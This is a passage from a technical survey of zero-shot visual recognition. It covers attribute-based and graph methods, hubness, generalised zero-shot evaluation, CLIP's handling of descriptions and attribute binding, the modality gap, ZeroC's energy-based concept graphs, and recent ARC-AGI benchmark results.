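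Kampffmeyer and colleagues linked each class directly to all its ancestors and descendants, with learned weights that depend on distance, to reach distant nodes without repeated averaging. This model's accuracy was 26.6%, barely more than the 26.2% of their shallow network without the extra links. Its accuracy over all of the roughly 20,000 unseen ImageNet classes was 3.0%.

### Attributes that pictures don't show

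People choose attributes because they are true of a class, but they may not be visible in an image. Gao's slides list life habits and geographic information among the attributes. A photograph of a panda asleep on a rock is still labelled "eats bamboo", because people assign attributes to whole classes. If pandas are the only bamboo eaters in the training set, the "eats bamboo" classifier just detects pandas.

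Some attributes also can't be separated. With 40 seen animals, the training labels for an attribute are a column of 40 values. If every hoofed animal in the set grazes and no other animal does, "hooves" and "grazes" have identical columns, so their classifiers train on identical labels. Nothing in the data would make one classifier respond to feet and the other to eating grass. Similarly, DAP gives two unseen classes the same score whenever people have given them the same signature, however different the animals look.

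An attribute can be visible and separable and still look different on a new class, a problem known as projection domain shift. If tigers are the only striped animals in training, the classifier for stripes may respond to orange and black. It might then give a zebra photograph a probability of 0.1 for stripes. In the earlier example, the stripes factor would be 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5 for zebra and 0.9 / 0.8 ≈ 1.13 for horse, and DAP would predict horse. The written description of the zebra is correct, and the error comes from the features the classifier learned for stripes.

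Word-vector methods have the same problem, because a matrix that places tigers and lions correctly may move all zebra images to the wrong part of the space. One remedy is to let the model use unlabelled pictures of the unseen classes, although it then no longer works from a description alone. Xian and colleagues tested this with GFZSL, a method that treats each class as a cloud of image features and predicts the cloud's centre and spread from the attributes. Its accuracy on Animals with Attributes rose from 80.4% to 94.9% when it used unlabelled pictures of the test animals to reposition the clouds. Both figures are probably too high, since they come from an older split in which six of the ten "unseen" animals are also among the ImageNet classes used to train common image networks. The size of the gain still suggests that misplaced classes cause many of the errors.

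### Class vectors that attract too many images

Methods that look for the nearest class vector can also suffer from hubness, where a few class vectors are the nearest neighbours of far too many images. Let q be the point in word space to which a model maps an image, and y a class vector. The squared distance between them is

‖q − y‖² = ‖q‖² − 2q·y + ‖y‖².

The first term is the same for every class. The ranking therefore depends on q·y, which measures how well the image matches the class, and on ‖y‖², which is smaller for class vectors near the centre of the space. (The centre is at zero here.)

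Training the mapping by regression, which minimises squared error, gives the central vectors an extra advantage. When several answers are plausible for an image, the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is their average, which lies closer to the centre than the answers do. If the predictions shrink to a fraction s of their proper length, the matching term shrinks with them, while ‖y‖² stays the same.

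For example, suppose zebra is at (4, 0), otter at (0, 4) and cow at (1, 1). With s = 0.3, zebra images land at (1.2, 0), which is 2.8 from zebra but 1.02 from cow. Otter images land at (0, 1.2), also 2.8 from otter and 1.02 from cow. The model therefore classifies both as cows, even though the mapping gets their directions exactly right.

Reversing the mapping helps. If regression predicts image features from class vectors, the class vectors shrink and the images keep their full spread. The terms that decide the ranking become

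−2s x·y + s²‖y‖²,

where x is now the image itself. The length term shrinks faster than the matching term, so central classes lose their extra advantage. Using the same coordinates for both spaces to keep the example simple, a zebra image stays at (4, 0), while the class points move to (1.2, 0) for zebra, (0, 1.2) for otter and (0.3, 0.3) for cow. The image is 2.8 from zebra, 3.71 from cow and 4.18 from otter, so the answer is right. A cow image at (1, 1) only just goes to cow, at a distance of 0.99 against 1.02 for the others, and stronger shrinkage would make it go to one of them instead. Reversal therefore removes one bias and can introduce a milder one in the other direction.

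The graph methods already work in this direction, because they predict classifiers that apply to image features. Wang and colleagues also rescale every predicted classifier to length one, a step they found important. DeViSE maps images into word space but avoids squared error. In a review published by NIPS, the conference where DeViSE appeared, the reviewer quotes a passage saying that squared error gave poor results and a ranking loss did much better, and complains that the paper doesn't justify this. Hubness is a plausible explanation, since a ranking loss penalises any wrong class that scores too high, including a central one.

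### Seen classes as possible answers

All the accuracies so far come from tests in which only unseen classes were possible answers. In practice, someone who photographs an animal doesn't know whether the model was trained on that species. Generalised zero-shot evaluation therefore allows every class as an answer and measures accuracy separately on images of seen and unseen classes.

Xian and colleagues ran this test after designing a new split of Animals with Attributes that keeps the test animals out of the image network's training data. The new split alone reduced DAP's accuracy from 57.1% to 44.1%, with seen classes still excluded as answers. The table gives results for the new split. DeViSE uses the 85 attributes here instead of word vectors. ConSE classifies an image among the seen classes and averages their vectors, weighted by the predicted probabilities. ALE uses the same bilinear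 score as DeViSE, with a ranking loss that puts more emphasis on the top of the list.

| Method | Unseen-class images, only unseen answers allowed | Unseen-class images, all answers allowed | Seen-class images, all answers allowed | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAP | 44.1% | 0.0% | 88.7% | 0.0% |
| ConSE | 45.6% | 0.4% | 88.6% | 0.8% |
| DeViSE | 54.2% | 13.4% | 68.7% | 22.4% |
| ALE | 59.9% | 16.8% | 76.1% | 27.5% |

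The harmonic mean of the seen accuracy S and the unseen accuracy U is

H = 2SU / (S + U).

The harmonic mean is high only if both accuracies are high. An ordinary average would rank DAP (44.4%) above DeViSE (41.1%), even though DAP's accuracy on unseen animals rounds to 0.0%.

This probably happens because training raises the scores of seen classes on their own images and never includes images of unseen classes, where seen classes should score below the correct one. The effect is clearest in ConSE. If the classifier rates an okapi image as 90% zebra and 10% deer, the image gets a vector very close to zebra's, so the model answers "zebra" whenever that label is allowed.

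Better class vectors don't stop a model from favouring the classes it was trained on. Jayathilaka, Mu and Sattler (2020), in *Visual-Semantic Embedding Model Informed by Structured Knowledge*, retrained DeViSE on 300 ImageNet classes and tested it on unseen classes that share a WordNet parent with a seen one. Its accuracy fell from 48.63% to 0.55% when the possible answers included the training labels. With class vectors computed from WordNet's links, accuracy fell from 53.01% to 1.64%.

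The graph methods lost less accuracy, and their top-ten results help explain the errors. When Wang and colleagues allowed the 1,000 seen classes as answers too, top-answer accuracy on nearby classes fell from 19.8% to 9.7%. But the right class was still among the top ten 57.0% of the time, down from 65.4%. So in many cases the description had brought the model close to the right class, but a few seen classes scored slightly higher.

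This suggests correcting the scores without changing the descriptions. Kampffmeyer and colleagues mention rescaling the scores of seen classes, or adding a detector that first decides whether an image belongs to a new class. Xian and colleagues tested such a detector with CMT, a neural network that maps images to class vectors. On Animals with Attributes, it raised accuracy on unseen classes from 0.9% to 8.4% and barely changed accuracy on seen ones. Accuracy on unseen classes was still poor, so the balance of the scores can't be the whole problem.

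### What replaced these methods

Generative methods use the descriptions of unseen classes to produce artificial training examples of them. Some produce image features, while CADA-VAE produces points in a compressed space learned from both images and descriptions. An ordinary classifier then trains on seen and unseen classes together. This directly addresses the imbalance between seen and unseen classes, but the artificial examples can only be as good as the link between description and appearance that the generative model learned from seen classes.

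The larger change came from vision-language models such as CLIP, which learn from huge collections of captioned images. Like DeViSE, they compare an image vector with a text vector, but their image and text networks are trained together, and a user can describe a class in a phrase or a sentence.

Graphs have remained in use. *Recognizing Unseen Objects via Multimodal Intensive Knowledge Graph Propagation* (2023) keeps the classic split between seen and unseen classes but attaches a text description and images to the nodes as well as a name. *Label Propagation for Zero-shot Classification with Vision-Language Models* (2024) builds a graph whose nodes are images and class names, then spreads the names along links between similar items. The method failed when a single search looked for each image's nearest neighbours among images and names together, because hardly any paths led from an image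 to its correct name. With separate searches for neighbouring images and neighbouring names, five links per node were enough to connect 71.4% of the images to the right name.

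## Do vision-language models use the descriptions they are given?

CLIP-style models use the words in a description but make little use of how those words are combined. A caption that mentions a cube helps them find pictures of cubes, but swapping the colours in a caption about a red cube and a blue sphere barely changes its score. This limits grounding, because most descriptions convey more than a list of their words would. It also affects readout, because some researchers have offered such descriptions as explanations of a model's decisions.

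### How CLIP compares an image with a sentence

OpenAI released CLIP in 2021 after training it on 400 million captioned images. CLIP has two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a single vector of length one, so the dot product of an image vector and a text vector is their cosine similarity. This similarity is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

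Each training step takes a batch of N images with their captions. It raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N wrong ones. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, write the image-to-text half of this "contrastive" loss as

−(1/N) Σᵢ log [exp(xᵢ·yᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ·yⱼ / τ)],

where xᵢ is the vector of image i, yⱼ is the vector of caption j, and τ is a learned "temperature" that ended up at 0.01. The other half swaps the roles of images and captions.

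To classify a picture, a user writes a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a zebra", and CLIP picks the class whose prompt is most similar to the image. *Localized Conformal Prediction for Image Classification with Vision-Language Models* (2026) turns the similarities into probabilities with the same kind of fraction. Because the temperature is low, a picture with a similarity of 0.30 to the zebra prompt and 0.27 to the horse prompt has odds of e³, or about 20 to 1, for zebra over horse.

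### Descriptions as explanations

Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, asked the language model GPT-3 which visual features distinguish each class in a photo. They turned every answer into a short text such as "tiger, which has stripes" and scored a class by averaging:

s(c, x) = (1 / |D(c)|) Σ φ(d, x).

D(c) is the set of descriptors for class c, and φ(d, x) is CLIP's similarity between image x and the text for descriptor d. Menon and Vondrick call this explainable by construction, because anyone can look up which descriptors scored highly. In their example, we can tell that an image got the label "tiger" because of the stripes and not the tail.

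Using descriptions instead of the bare class name raised one version of CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet from 58.46% to 62.97%. When both methods used the 80 prompt templates that CLIP's developers wrote for ImageNet, the gain shrank to 0.39 points, from 63.37% to 63.76%. Most of the original gain therefore seems to come from having more or better sentences around the name.

Their test on new concepts is more convincing. The word game Wordle and the ship Ever Given's blocking of the Suez Canal both became famous after CLIP was trained. Menon and Vondrick added a few pictures of each to 50,000 ImageNet images and searched with descriptors that did not rely on the name. Every added picture came up in the top ten. Searching by name found none of the Wordle pictures and 10% of the ship pictures. The test covers only two concepts, but the name can't explain the descriptors' success.

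They also changed CLIP's behaviour by editing the descriptions it was given. GPT-3's description of a wedding had the groom in a tuxedo, so they wrote further versions with a dashiki, a kimono and other clothing. CLIP then recognised many more photographs of non-Western weddings. Some of this gain may have come from the number of versions, because an image counted as a wedding if any of the five outscored the other classes.

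### Random words in place of descriptions

Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, noticed that many GPT-3 descriptors named features that were wrong or not visible in photographs, such as "webbed feet" for the dish Peking duck. They replaced the descriptors with random words and characters, so that a prompt might describe a waffle as "foot loud" or "jmhj, !J#m". The table gives average accuracy over eight datasets with the same version of CLIP.

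| Text added to the class name | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.34% |
| GPT-3 descriptors of the class | 58.56% |
| One random set of GPT-3 descriptors, the same for every class | 58.16% |
| Random words and characters | 58.57% |
| GPT-3 descriptors of a different class | 55.03% |

Random text did as well as real descriptions. With two other versions of CLIP, the real descriptions were ahead by only 0.2 and 0.6 points. Roth and colleagues attribute most of the gain to averaging. Each added piece of text moves the prompt's vector a little, and the average over many of them depends less on the particular wording. Adding noise directly to the class vectors didn't help, so the variation has to come from text that passes through the encoder.

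The control shows that a rise in accuracy doesn't prove CLIP uses the content of the descriptions, but other results show that the content has some effect. Descriptions of the wrong class lowered accuracy by 3.5 points (last row of the table), and on a set of satellite images accuracy fell from 43.29% to 33.63%. Roth and colleagues also found that real descriptors changed more individual predictions than random text did, even on datasets where random text gave higher accuracy. Adding real descriptors to prompts that already had random text and a general category (as in "a photo of a food: a waffle") raised average accuracy from 59.47% to 60.21%, so the content helps only slightly in ordinary classification.

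The control is more damaging to the explanations. The descriptor scores in a chart do average to the class score, but every text contains the class name. Suppose a photograph of a tiger scores 0.31 with "tiger, which has stripes" and 0.30 with "tiger, which has foot loud". A chart that shows 0.31 next to "stripes" attributes to the stripes a score that comes almost entirely from the word "tiger". *MADS* (2025) likewise criticizes later methods of this kind for relying heavily on what the model has already learned about class names.

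### Word order and relations

A description can also include how things relate, and then word order matters. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) tests whether models are sensitive to word order, using a benchmark called ARO with more than 50,000 test cases. In one part, a model is given a photograph and chooses between two captions such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". In another, the wrong caption swaps the attributes of two objects, so that a crouched cat beside an open door becomes an open cat beside a crouched door. CLIP got 63% of the relations and 62% of the attributes right, where guessing would get 50%. Another model, BLIP, did much better on attributes, with 88% right.

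Yuksekgonul and colleagues then shuffled the words in the captions of two standard image-search tests. Most models lost very little accuracy. A caption that contains "horse", "grass" and "eating", in any order, usually identifies its picture among thousands of others. Contrastive training involves much the same task, so a model gains little by encoding word order. To address this, the researchers trained CLIP further with rearranged captions as extra wrong answers. The resulting model, NegCLIP, raised accuracy to 81% on relations and 71% on attributes.

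But a model can reject "the grass is eating the horse" without seeing the picture. In *SugarCrepe*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave the captions from existing benchmarks to two text-only models, one that rates plausibility and one that checks grammar. These models matched or beat the best of 17 CLIP models on nine of ten tasks.

SugarCrepe uses ChatGPT to write sensible wrong captions, removes by hand any that are true of the picture, and balances the set until blind models, which see only the captions, score about 50%. NegCLIP's advantage is smaller on this benchmark. On swapped captions made in the older way, ordinary further training gave 68.81% accuracy, and training with swaps on the same pictures gave 94.48%. On SugarCrepe's swaps, the figures were 70.83% and 76.21%. Much of the earlier improvement probably came from learning to spot odd sentences.

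The models still showed the original weakness on the better test. When the wrong caption replaced one object with another, the best CLIP model was right 96.85% of the time, close to the human score of 100%. When the wrong caption swapped two attributes, the best model scored 74.92% and people again scored 100%. When it swapped two objects, the scores were 67.48% and 99%.

### Red cube, blue sphere

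Keeping track of which attribute belongs to which object is called binding. It is easy to see why a single vector can fail at it. Suppose a text encoder gives each word a vector and adds them up, with red = (1, 0), blue = (0, 1), cube = (1, 1) and sphere = (−1, 1). Then

red cube + blue sphere = (2, 1) + (−1, 2) = (1, 3),
blue cube + red sphere = (1, 2) + (0, 1) = (1, 3).

The two captions have the same vector, so they get the same score with every image. Neither a better image encoder nor longer vectors can change this. Lo (2026) proves this in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders* for any text encoder whose output depends only on which words occur and how often.

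Multiplying within each object avoids the problem. If we multiply the colour and shape vectors number by number before adding the objects together, we get

red cube + blue sphere = (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1),
blue cube + red sphere = (0, 1) + (−1, 0) = (−1, 1).

Lo shows that suitable vectors exist, so one vector per caption is enough in principle. Lo also shows that any impossibility result, such as the earlier claim by Kang and colleagues that CLIP-style models can't bind at all, requires an extra assumption.

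Lo also quantifies the explanation that Yuksekgonul and colleagues gave by calculating how little binding can lower the training loss. In a simplified loss with one wrong caption per image, the loss of a model that ignores pairings is higher than that of a model that binds by at most about p log 2, plus a term that is tiny when other captions are easy to reject. Here p is the chance that the wrong caption contains the same words as the right one. If that happens once in 10,000 times, binding lowers the loss by only about 0.00007.

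Existing models could place swapped captions farther apart, even if they need to keep them fairly close because sentences with similar words usually have similar meanings. Lo calculates how far apart two swapped captions could be while staying equally close to a neutral list of their words. In 18 models, the actual distance was about 25–35% of that maximum. For one common version of CLIP, it was 0.24 out of a possible 0.94. NegCLIP came closest to its maximum.

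Nested descriptions may face a stricter limit. If an encoder combines b parts at each level and rescales the result, swapping two parts at depth D changes the similarity by only 2b⁻ᴰ. With two parts per level, that is 1 at the first level, 0.5 at the second and 0.25 at the third. For vectors of 512 numbers, the length that CLIP commonly uses, Lo puts the smallest reliable difference at 10/√512, or about 0.44, so a swap at the third level is too small to detect reliably. This limit applies to encoders that build vectors by repeated combination, but not to an encoder that had memorised every caption.

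### Lost in the encoders or in the matching?

CLIP's image and text encoders each record a good deal about which properties belong to which objects, rather than simply adding up words. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, tested CLIP on computer-drawn scenes with two coloured shapes. CLIP chose the correct caption over one with the colours swapped 56% of the time. They then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read one property from a vector, to report the colour of a particular shape. The probes picked the right colour out of eight 96% of the time from image vectors and 100% of the time from text vectors, even for combinations of colour and shape absent from their training data.

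When Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders to recognise colours without tying them to objects, probes still got 66% on images and 85% on text, so high probe accuracy is weaker evidence of those ties than it seems. A second experiment supports their case better. They left both of CLIP's encoders unchanged and trained one matrix to transform the text vectors, using swapped captions as wrong answers. Accuracy on test images of the drawn scenes rose from 58% to 95%. On SugarCrepe's swaps it rose from 62% to 74%, about level with NegCLIP, which retrains the whole of CLIP. Much of the failure on simple scenes therefore comes from a mismatch between the encoders, but a linear correction leaves many errors on real photographs.

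The mismatch probably arises because each encoder has learned its combinations of colour and shape case by case, so their vectors for a new combination need not match. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026), Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh found that CLIP's vector for a scene is roughly the sum of one vector per object. Subtracting the vector for a red cube and adding the one for a blue cube gives approximately the vector of the edited scene. This is why probes can find which colour belongs to which shape. However, the vector for "red cube" doesn't follow from "red" and "cube" by any simple rule. Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict CLIP's vectors from lists of colours and shapes. On new combinations, the predicted vectors usually contained the right colours and shapes, but for CLIP's image encoder, accuracy on how they were combined never exceeded 20%.

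Uselis and colleagues also trained CLIP-style models from scratch on artificial scenes. With 125,000 possible objects, increasing the share seen in training from 30% to 40% raised recognition of unseen objects from below chance to nearly perfect. The successful models' vectors fitted a formula with products of colour and shape, like the multiplication above, much better than one with only sums. This is good evidence that the failure is not built into single-vector models, but web captions are far less systematic training data than every third combination of a few artificial properties.

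### The modality gap

CLIP's image and text vectors also lie in separate regions of their shared space. Liang and colleagues named this the modality gap and measured it as the distance between the average image vector and the average text vector. The gap was 0.82 for 5,000 captioned photographs, which is large when every vector has length one.

One explanation is that the gap between image and text embeddings exists from the start of training. A deep network with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone. In one untrained image network, pairs of vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.99. CLIP's two encoders start with different random weights, so their cones differ, and the contrastive loss then keeps them apart. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that a gap remains even in an idealised set-up without separate starting cones, and attributes it to contrastive training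 itself. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other proposed causes, including too little training and captions that leave out much of the picture.

Whether the gap matters depends on the task. Shifting every class vector t by the same vector g changes its score with image x to

x·(t + g) = x·t + x·g.

The last term is the same for every class, so it does not affect the ranking, although rescaling the shifted vectors to length one can change the ranking somewhat. In a search through a mixed collection of pictures and sentences, however, the query "a dog" may be closer to an unrelated sentence than to a photograph of a dog. This may be why the label-spreading method in the previous section needed separate searches for images and names.

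The experimental results are similarly mixed. Liang and colleagues improved CLIP's accuracy on several tasks by changing the size of the gap, sometimes by widening it. *Decipher the Modality Gap* cites two studies in which narrowing the gap after training could make results worse, while *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment* (2025) cites harm from the gap in video understanding and object detection. *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) concludes that the gap has no single consequence or remedy across tasks, which is consistent with the arithmetic above. Closing the gap with a shift wouldn't enable CLIP to bind colors to objects, because the shift would move "red cube, blue sphere" and "blue cube, red sphere" by the same amount and leave the difference between them unchanged.

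### Models that keep many vectors

Multimodal language models such as LLaVA and Qwen2-VL take in an image as a sequence of vectors rather than a single one, so the additive argument doesn't apply to them directly. Uselis and colleagues cite studies in which language models used a shared internal tag to mark words that belong together.

Having more vectors is not enough to match attributes to the right objects. *ABE-CLIP* (2025) compares individual words with patches of an image and finds that "red" can still attach to a cylinder when the caption says that the cube is red. It corrects this by moving each object's vector towards its own attribute and away from the other attributes. Koishigarina and colleagues also mention an earlier test in which LLaVA-1.5, which uses one of CLIP's image encoders, did poorly at finding a red sphere among green spheres and red cubes. A linear classifier on CLIP's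 image vectors found the sphere more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects, so the information may have been available to LLaVA. LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023, so its failure is weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

*Zero-Shot Fine-Grained Image Classification Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives a multimodal language model an image and descriptions of the classes in place of their names, then asks which description fits or measures the probability that the model answers "Yes". This set-up would test description use more cleanly. Combining it with Roth and colleagues' method of swapping descriptions between classes would separate the effect of the descriptions from that of what the model learned in training. If the model uses the descriptions, swapping those of two classes should swap its answers.

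## Can a new visual concept be assembled from a graph of known parts and relations?

A new visual concept can be assembled from known parts and relations, at least for simple shapes in a small grid world. *ZeroC* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) learns lines and the relations between them from labelled examples, then recognises letters such as E and F from graphs alone. These graphs record which parts are related and how, information that CLIP often loses when it matches a caption to a picture. ZeroC can also turn a picture of an unfamiliar shape into a graph, so it tests both grounding and readout.

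### Energies for parts and relations

ZeroC consists of energy-based models, which are neural networks that output a single number, the energy, that is low when the inputs fit together and high when they don't. ZeroC's concept model takes an image x, a mask m that marks some of the image's pixels, and a concept label c. The energy E(x, m, line) should be low if the marked pixels form a line. The relation model takes an image, two masks, and a relation label, so E(x, m₁, m₂, parallel) should be low if the masks mark two parallel objects.

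To build a model of a new concept, ZeroC adds up one energy for each node of its graph and one for each edge:

E(x, m, c) = Σᵢ E(x, mᵢ, cᵢ) + Σⱼ E(x, mⱼ₁, mⱼ₂, rⱼ).

The first sum runs over the parts and the second over the relations. The combined mask m covers every pixel that any part's mask covers. This step needs no training and no picture of the new concept.

As a graph, the letter F has three nodes, all labelled "line": an upright, a top bar and a middle bar. Its three edges specify that the top bar meets the upright at its end, the middle bar meets it partway along, and the two bars are parallel. Suppose each node or edge term has an energy of −1 if it fits the image and +1 if it doesn't. With the masks on the right lines, the total is −6. If we swap the masks of the two bars, all three masks still mark lines and the bars are still parallel, but both contacts with the upright are wrong,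 so the total rises to −2. Adding word vectors gave "red cube, blue sphere" and "blue cube, red sphere" the same total, but the energy changes when the masks are swapped because each relation term applies to a particular pair of masks.

The sum also has to tell apart graphs of different sizes, which is hard because every E contains an F. On a picture of an E, all three lines and three relations in the graph for F fit, and the graph has no term for the bottom bar, so its total is −6. The graph for E has four lines and six relations, so its total is −10, and it wins because its total is lower. On a picture of an F, one line in the graph for E and that line's three relations don't fit, so the total is −6 + 4 = −2, and F wins with −6. If fitting terms had an energy of +0.1 instead of −1, F would win on pictures of E too, with a total of 0.6 against 1.0.

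The energies therefore need suitable levels as well as the right order. Standard training mainly pushes the energy of a correct mask below that of wrong masks for the same image and label. Wu and colleagues added a term that keeps the energies of all correct examples close together. Without this term, accuracy on letters fell from 84.5% to 43.6%.

### Finding an E among ten lines

In a real test, nobody tells ZeroC which pixels belong to which part. Take a picture that contains an E, a T and a rectangle, with four, two and four lines. To match the graph for E, ZeroC has to assign one of these ten lines to each of the graph's four nodes, which it could do in

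10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040

ways. Only two of them are right, and they mark the same pixels, since exchanging the top and bottom bars doesn't change the graph. With 20 lines there would be 116,280 assignments. Finding a small graph inside a larger one is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case.

ZeroC doesn't try the assignments one by one. It starts from random masks and repeatedly adjusts all of them together:

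new m = m − (λ/2) ∇E + noise.

Here λ is the step size, and ∇E is the gradient, which points in the direction of the fastest rise in energy. Subtracting it moves the masks towards lower energy, while the noise helps them leave poor arrangements. Wu and colleagues used 150 steps. To classify a picture, ZeroC runs 64 sets of masks for each candidate concept, or 9,600 updates per candidate, and chooses the concept with the lowest energy found. Wu and colleagues report that the running time stays fairly constant as pictures get more crowded. But the number of wrong assignments grows quickly with crowding, and a fixed number of steps can't guarantee that ZeroC finds the right one.

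### Results on unseen concepts

Wu and colleagues tested ZeroC on two artificial datasets. In the first, they trained it on lines and three relations (parallel, touching at the end and touching in the middle), then gave it graphs for the letters E, F and A. In the second, they trained it on whole E-shapes and rectangles with the relations "inside", "enclose" and "non-overlap". Each new concept in the second dataset consists of one E and two rectangles, and the concepts differ only in how these shapes are nested. In one, the E is inside a rectangle, which is inside the other rectangle.

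The table gives classification accuracy. For comparison, Wu and colleagues adapted the zero-shot method CADA-VAE by giving it a list of each concept's parts and relations.

| Method | Letters | Nested shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most common class | 46.5% | 53.5% |
| CADA-VAE | 18.0% | 66.0% |
| ZeroC | 84.5% | 70.5% |
| ZeroC without relation terms | 62.5% | 32.5% |
| ZeroC without part terms | 67.0% | 55.0% |

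The best evidence that ZeroC uses the graph is its 32.5% accuracy on nested shapes without relation terms. The three concepts have identical parts, so a model given only the parts should do no better than chance, which is about 33%. Accuracy falls less on letters because the number of lines distinguishes F, which has three, from E and A, which have four.

The comparison with CADA-VAE is less informative. Its accuracy on letters is far below guessing, and Wu and colleagues traced this to the descriptions it was given. Each training description was a list with only one part or relation switched on, while the list for an E has ten entries switched on. CADA-VAE's image vectors fell into rough clusters by letter, so it had much of the visual information it needed. On nested shapes, ZeroC's lead of 4.5 points amounts to nine of the 200 test pictures, too few to establish that it is better.

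Wu and colleagues also measured how well ZeroC marks a concept's pixels when the picture contains unrelated shapes. The score is the number of pixels in both the predicted and true masks, divided by the number in either. ZeroC scored 72.5% on letters and 84.7% on nested shapes. Removing the relation terms lowered the letter score to 45.3% but barely changed the nested-shape score (84.3%). This makes sense because marking one E and two rectangles gives the right pixels however they are nested.

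### From a picture to a graph

To read a graph out of a picture, ZeroC reverses the procedure:

1. It sets up more masks than it expects to need and adjusts them together to lower the line energies, with a penalty for overlap.
2. It discards the masks that end up empty.
3. It chooses the best relation for every pair of remaining masks.
4. It makes each mask a node and each relation an edge.

The spare masks have to stay empty, which again depends on the level of the energies. Wu and colleagues prove that the method can be correct only if

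E(right) < E(empty) < E(wrong),

and E(empty) is also lower than E(right) plus the overlap penalty. If an empty mask had a higher energy than a wrong one, the spare masks would settle on random pixels. If it had a lower energy than a right one, ZeroC would leave out real lines. If the overlap penalty were too small, two masks would mark the same line. A further training term therefore places the empty mask's energy about halfway between right and wrong, which would be 0 in the example with −1 and +1.

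ZeroC recovered the whole graph without error 72.7% of the time. An object detector (Mask R-CNN) combined with a relation classifier did so 35.5% of the time, although Wu and colleagues had tuned it extensively. This measure is strict because a single mistake counts as a failure. The graph for E has ten nodes and edges, so a method that got each one right 90% of the time, independently, would recover the whole graph only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time. To reach 72.7% on such graphs, it would have to get each one right about 97% of the time.

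### Passing a concept from one model to another

Wu and colleagues then sent graphs from one ZeroC model, trained on flat images, to another, trained separately on three-dimensional scenes. In each of 200 tests, the first model received pictures of three unfamiliar shapes and sent only their graphs. The second model's task was to match each graph to one of three scenes.

| Graphs given to the second model | Classification accuracy |
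|---|---|
| None (global statistics only) | 33.3% |
| Graphs from the first model | 60.7% |
| Perfect graphs | 61.8% |

Replacing the first model's graphs with perfect ones would reduce the 39.3-point error by only 1.1 points, or about seven pictures out of 600. Most of the remaining error therefore comes from grounding, where the second model connects a graph to a scene.

More than a quarter of the graphs sent as messages contained a mistake, but a graph with one wrong edge may still fit the right scene better than it fits the other two. When the first model was trained without Wu and colleagues' extra terms, it recovered only 11.5% of graphs exactly, yet the second model still scored 50.5%. Mistakes in the graphs would probably matter more with 30 similar shapes to choose from instead of three.

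The second model found the shapes well, with masks that scored 94.4% on the pixel measure, but its classifications were wrong about 40% of the time. One possible reason is that marking a whole shape doesn't require knowing how its lines are arranged. Another is that classification has to compare energies from graphs of different sizes, where small errors in level matter most.

### The parts that people supply

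ZeroC assembles concepts from a vocabulary that people chose and labelled. Its training set had 44,000 examples of parts and 44,000 of relations, each with masks to identify the objects. A program that draws the pictures can also produce these labels, but Wu and colleagues say the shortage of labels is the main obstacle to using real photographs. One set of bird photographs, for example, labels beaks and bellies but not the relations between them. They also tried only one level of composition, so they did not build letters from lines and then words from those letters. On computer-drawn scenes of solid objects, where one concept was "a red object, a second object of the same colour, and a third of the same shape as the second", ZeroC's accuracy was 56.0%, against 45.3% for CADA-VAE.

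Two earlier systems needed fewer labels. In *The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner*, Mao, Gan and colleagues (2019) trained a model on pictures with questions and answers, such as "What is the shape of the red object?" and "cube". The model translates each question into a short program that might first select the red object and then query its shape. Each concept is a learned vector, and an object counts as a cube if its shape vector is close enough to the one for "cube". Nobody labels the objects as red or cubic, because the model's wrong answers are enough to correct the vectors.

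This model answered 98.9% of questions correctly on CLEVR, a standard set of computer-drawn scenes, after training on less than 10% of its images. With a tenth of the training images, two rival systems got 54.2% and 67.3%. But people supplied the programming language and an object detector trained on 4,000 scenes with marked objects. The model also needed help separating colour from shape. When cubes and cylinders had different colours in training, a model that learned directly from those scenes used colour to identify shape, a reasoning shortcut discussed in a later section. Mao and colleagues avoided this by fixing in advance the parts of the model that extract colour and shape.

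Shanahan, Nikiforou and colleagues (2019), in *An Explicitly Relational Neural Network Architecture*, went further and let a network called PrediNet find its own relations. PrediNet selects pairs of objects, projects each object onto a set of learned scales, and outputs the differences:

D = E₁W − E₂W.

E₁ and E₂ are the two objects' vectors, and each column of W defines one scale. If a column measured height, its entry in D would be the difference in the objects' heights. Each entry corresponds to a logical statement of the form "these two objects differ by d on scale i". PrediNet, trained only on labels for whole pictures, was the only one of five architectures to exceed 90% on all five tasks with unfamiliar shapes.

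Shanahan and colleagues converted PrediNet's output into a program in the logic language Prolog and ran queries on it, but said they had no intuitive understanding of the relations PrediNet had found. ZeroC's relations, by contrast, have readable names because people labelled thousands of examples of each one.

### Abstract visual reasoning in late 2026

In 2022, Wu and colleagues wrote that deep learning still could not recognise a concept from a symbolic description. General-purpose models have since nearly solved the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (now called ARC-AGI-1), the set of puzzles that inspired Wu and colleagues' datasets. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. This is harder in one respect than ZeroC's task, because the solver isn't given a symbolic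 description.

According to ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 reached 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in November 2026, 95.8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games on a 64 by 64 grid, in which the player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the benchmark in the spring, the best models scored below 1%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 now score above 97%. Smaller models are far behind. Claude Haiku 5.5, for example, scores 89.0% on ARC-AGI-1 but 2.8% on ARC-AGI-3.

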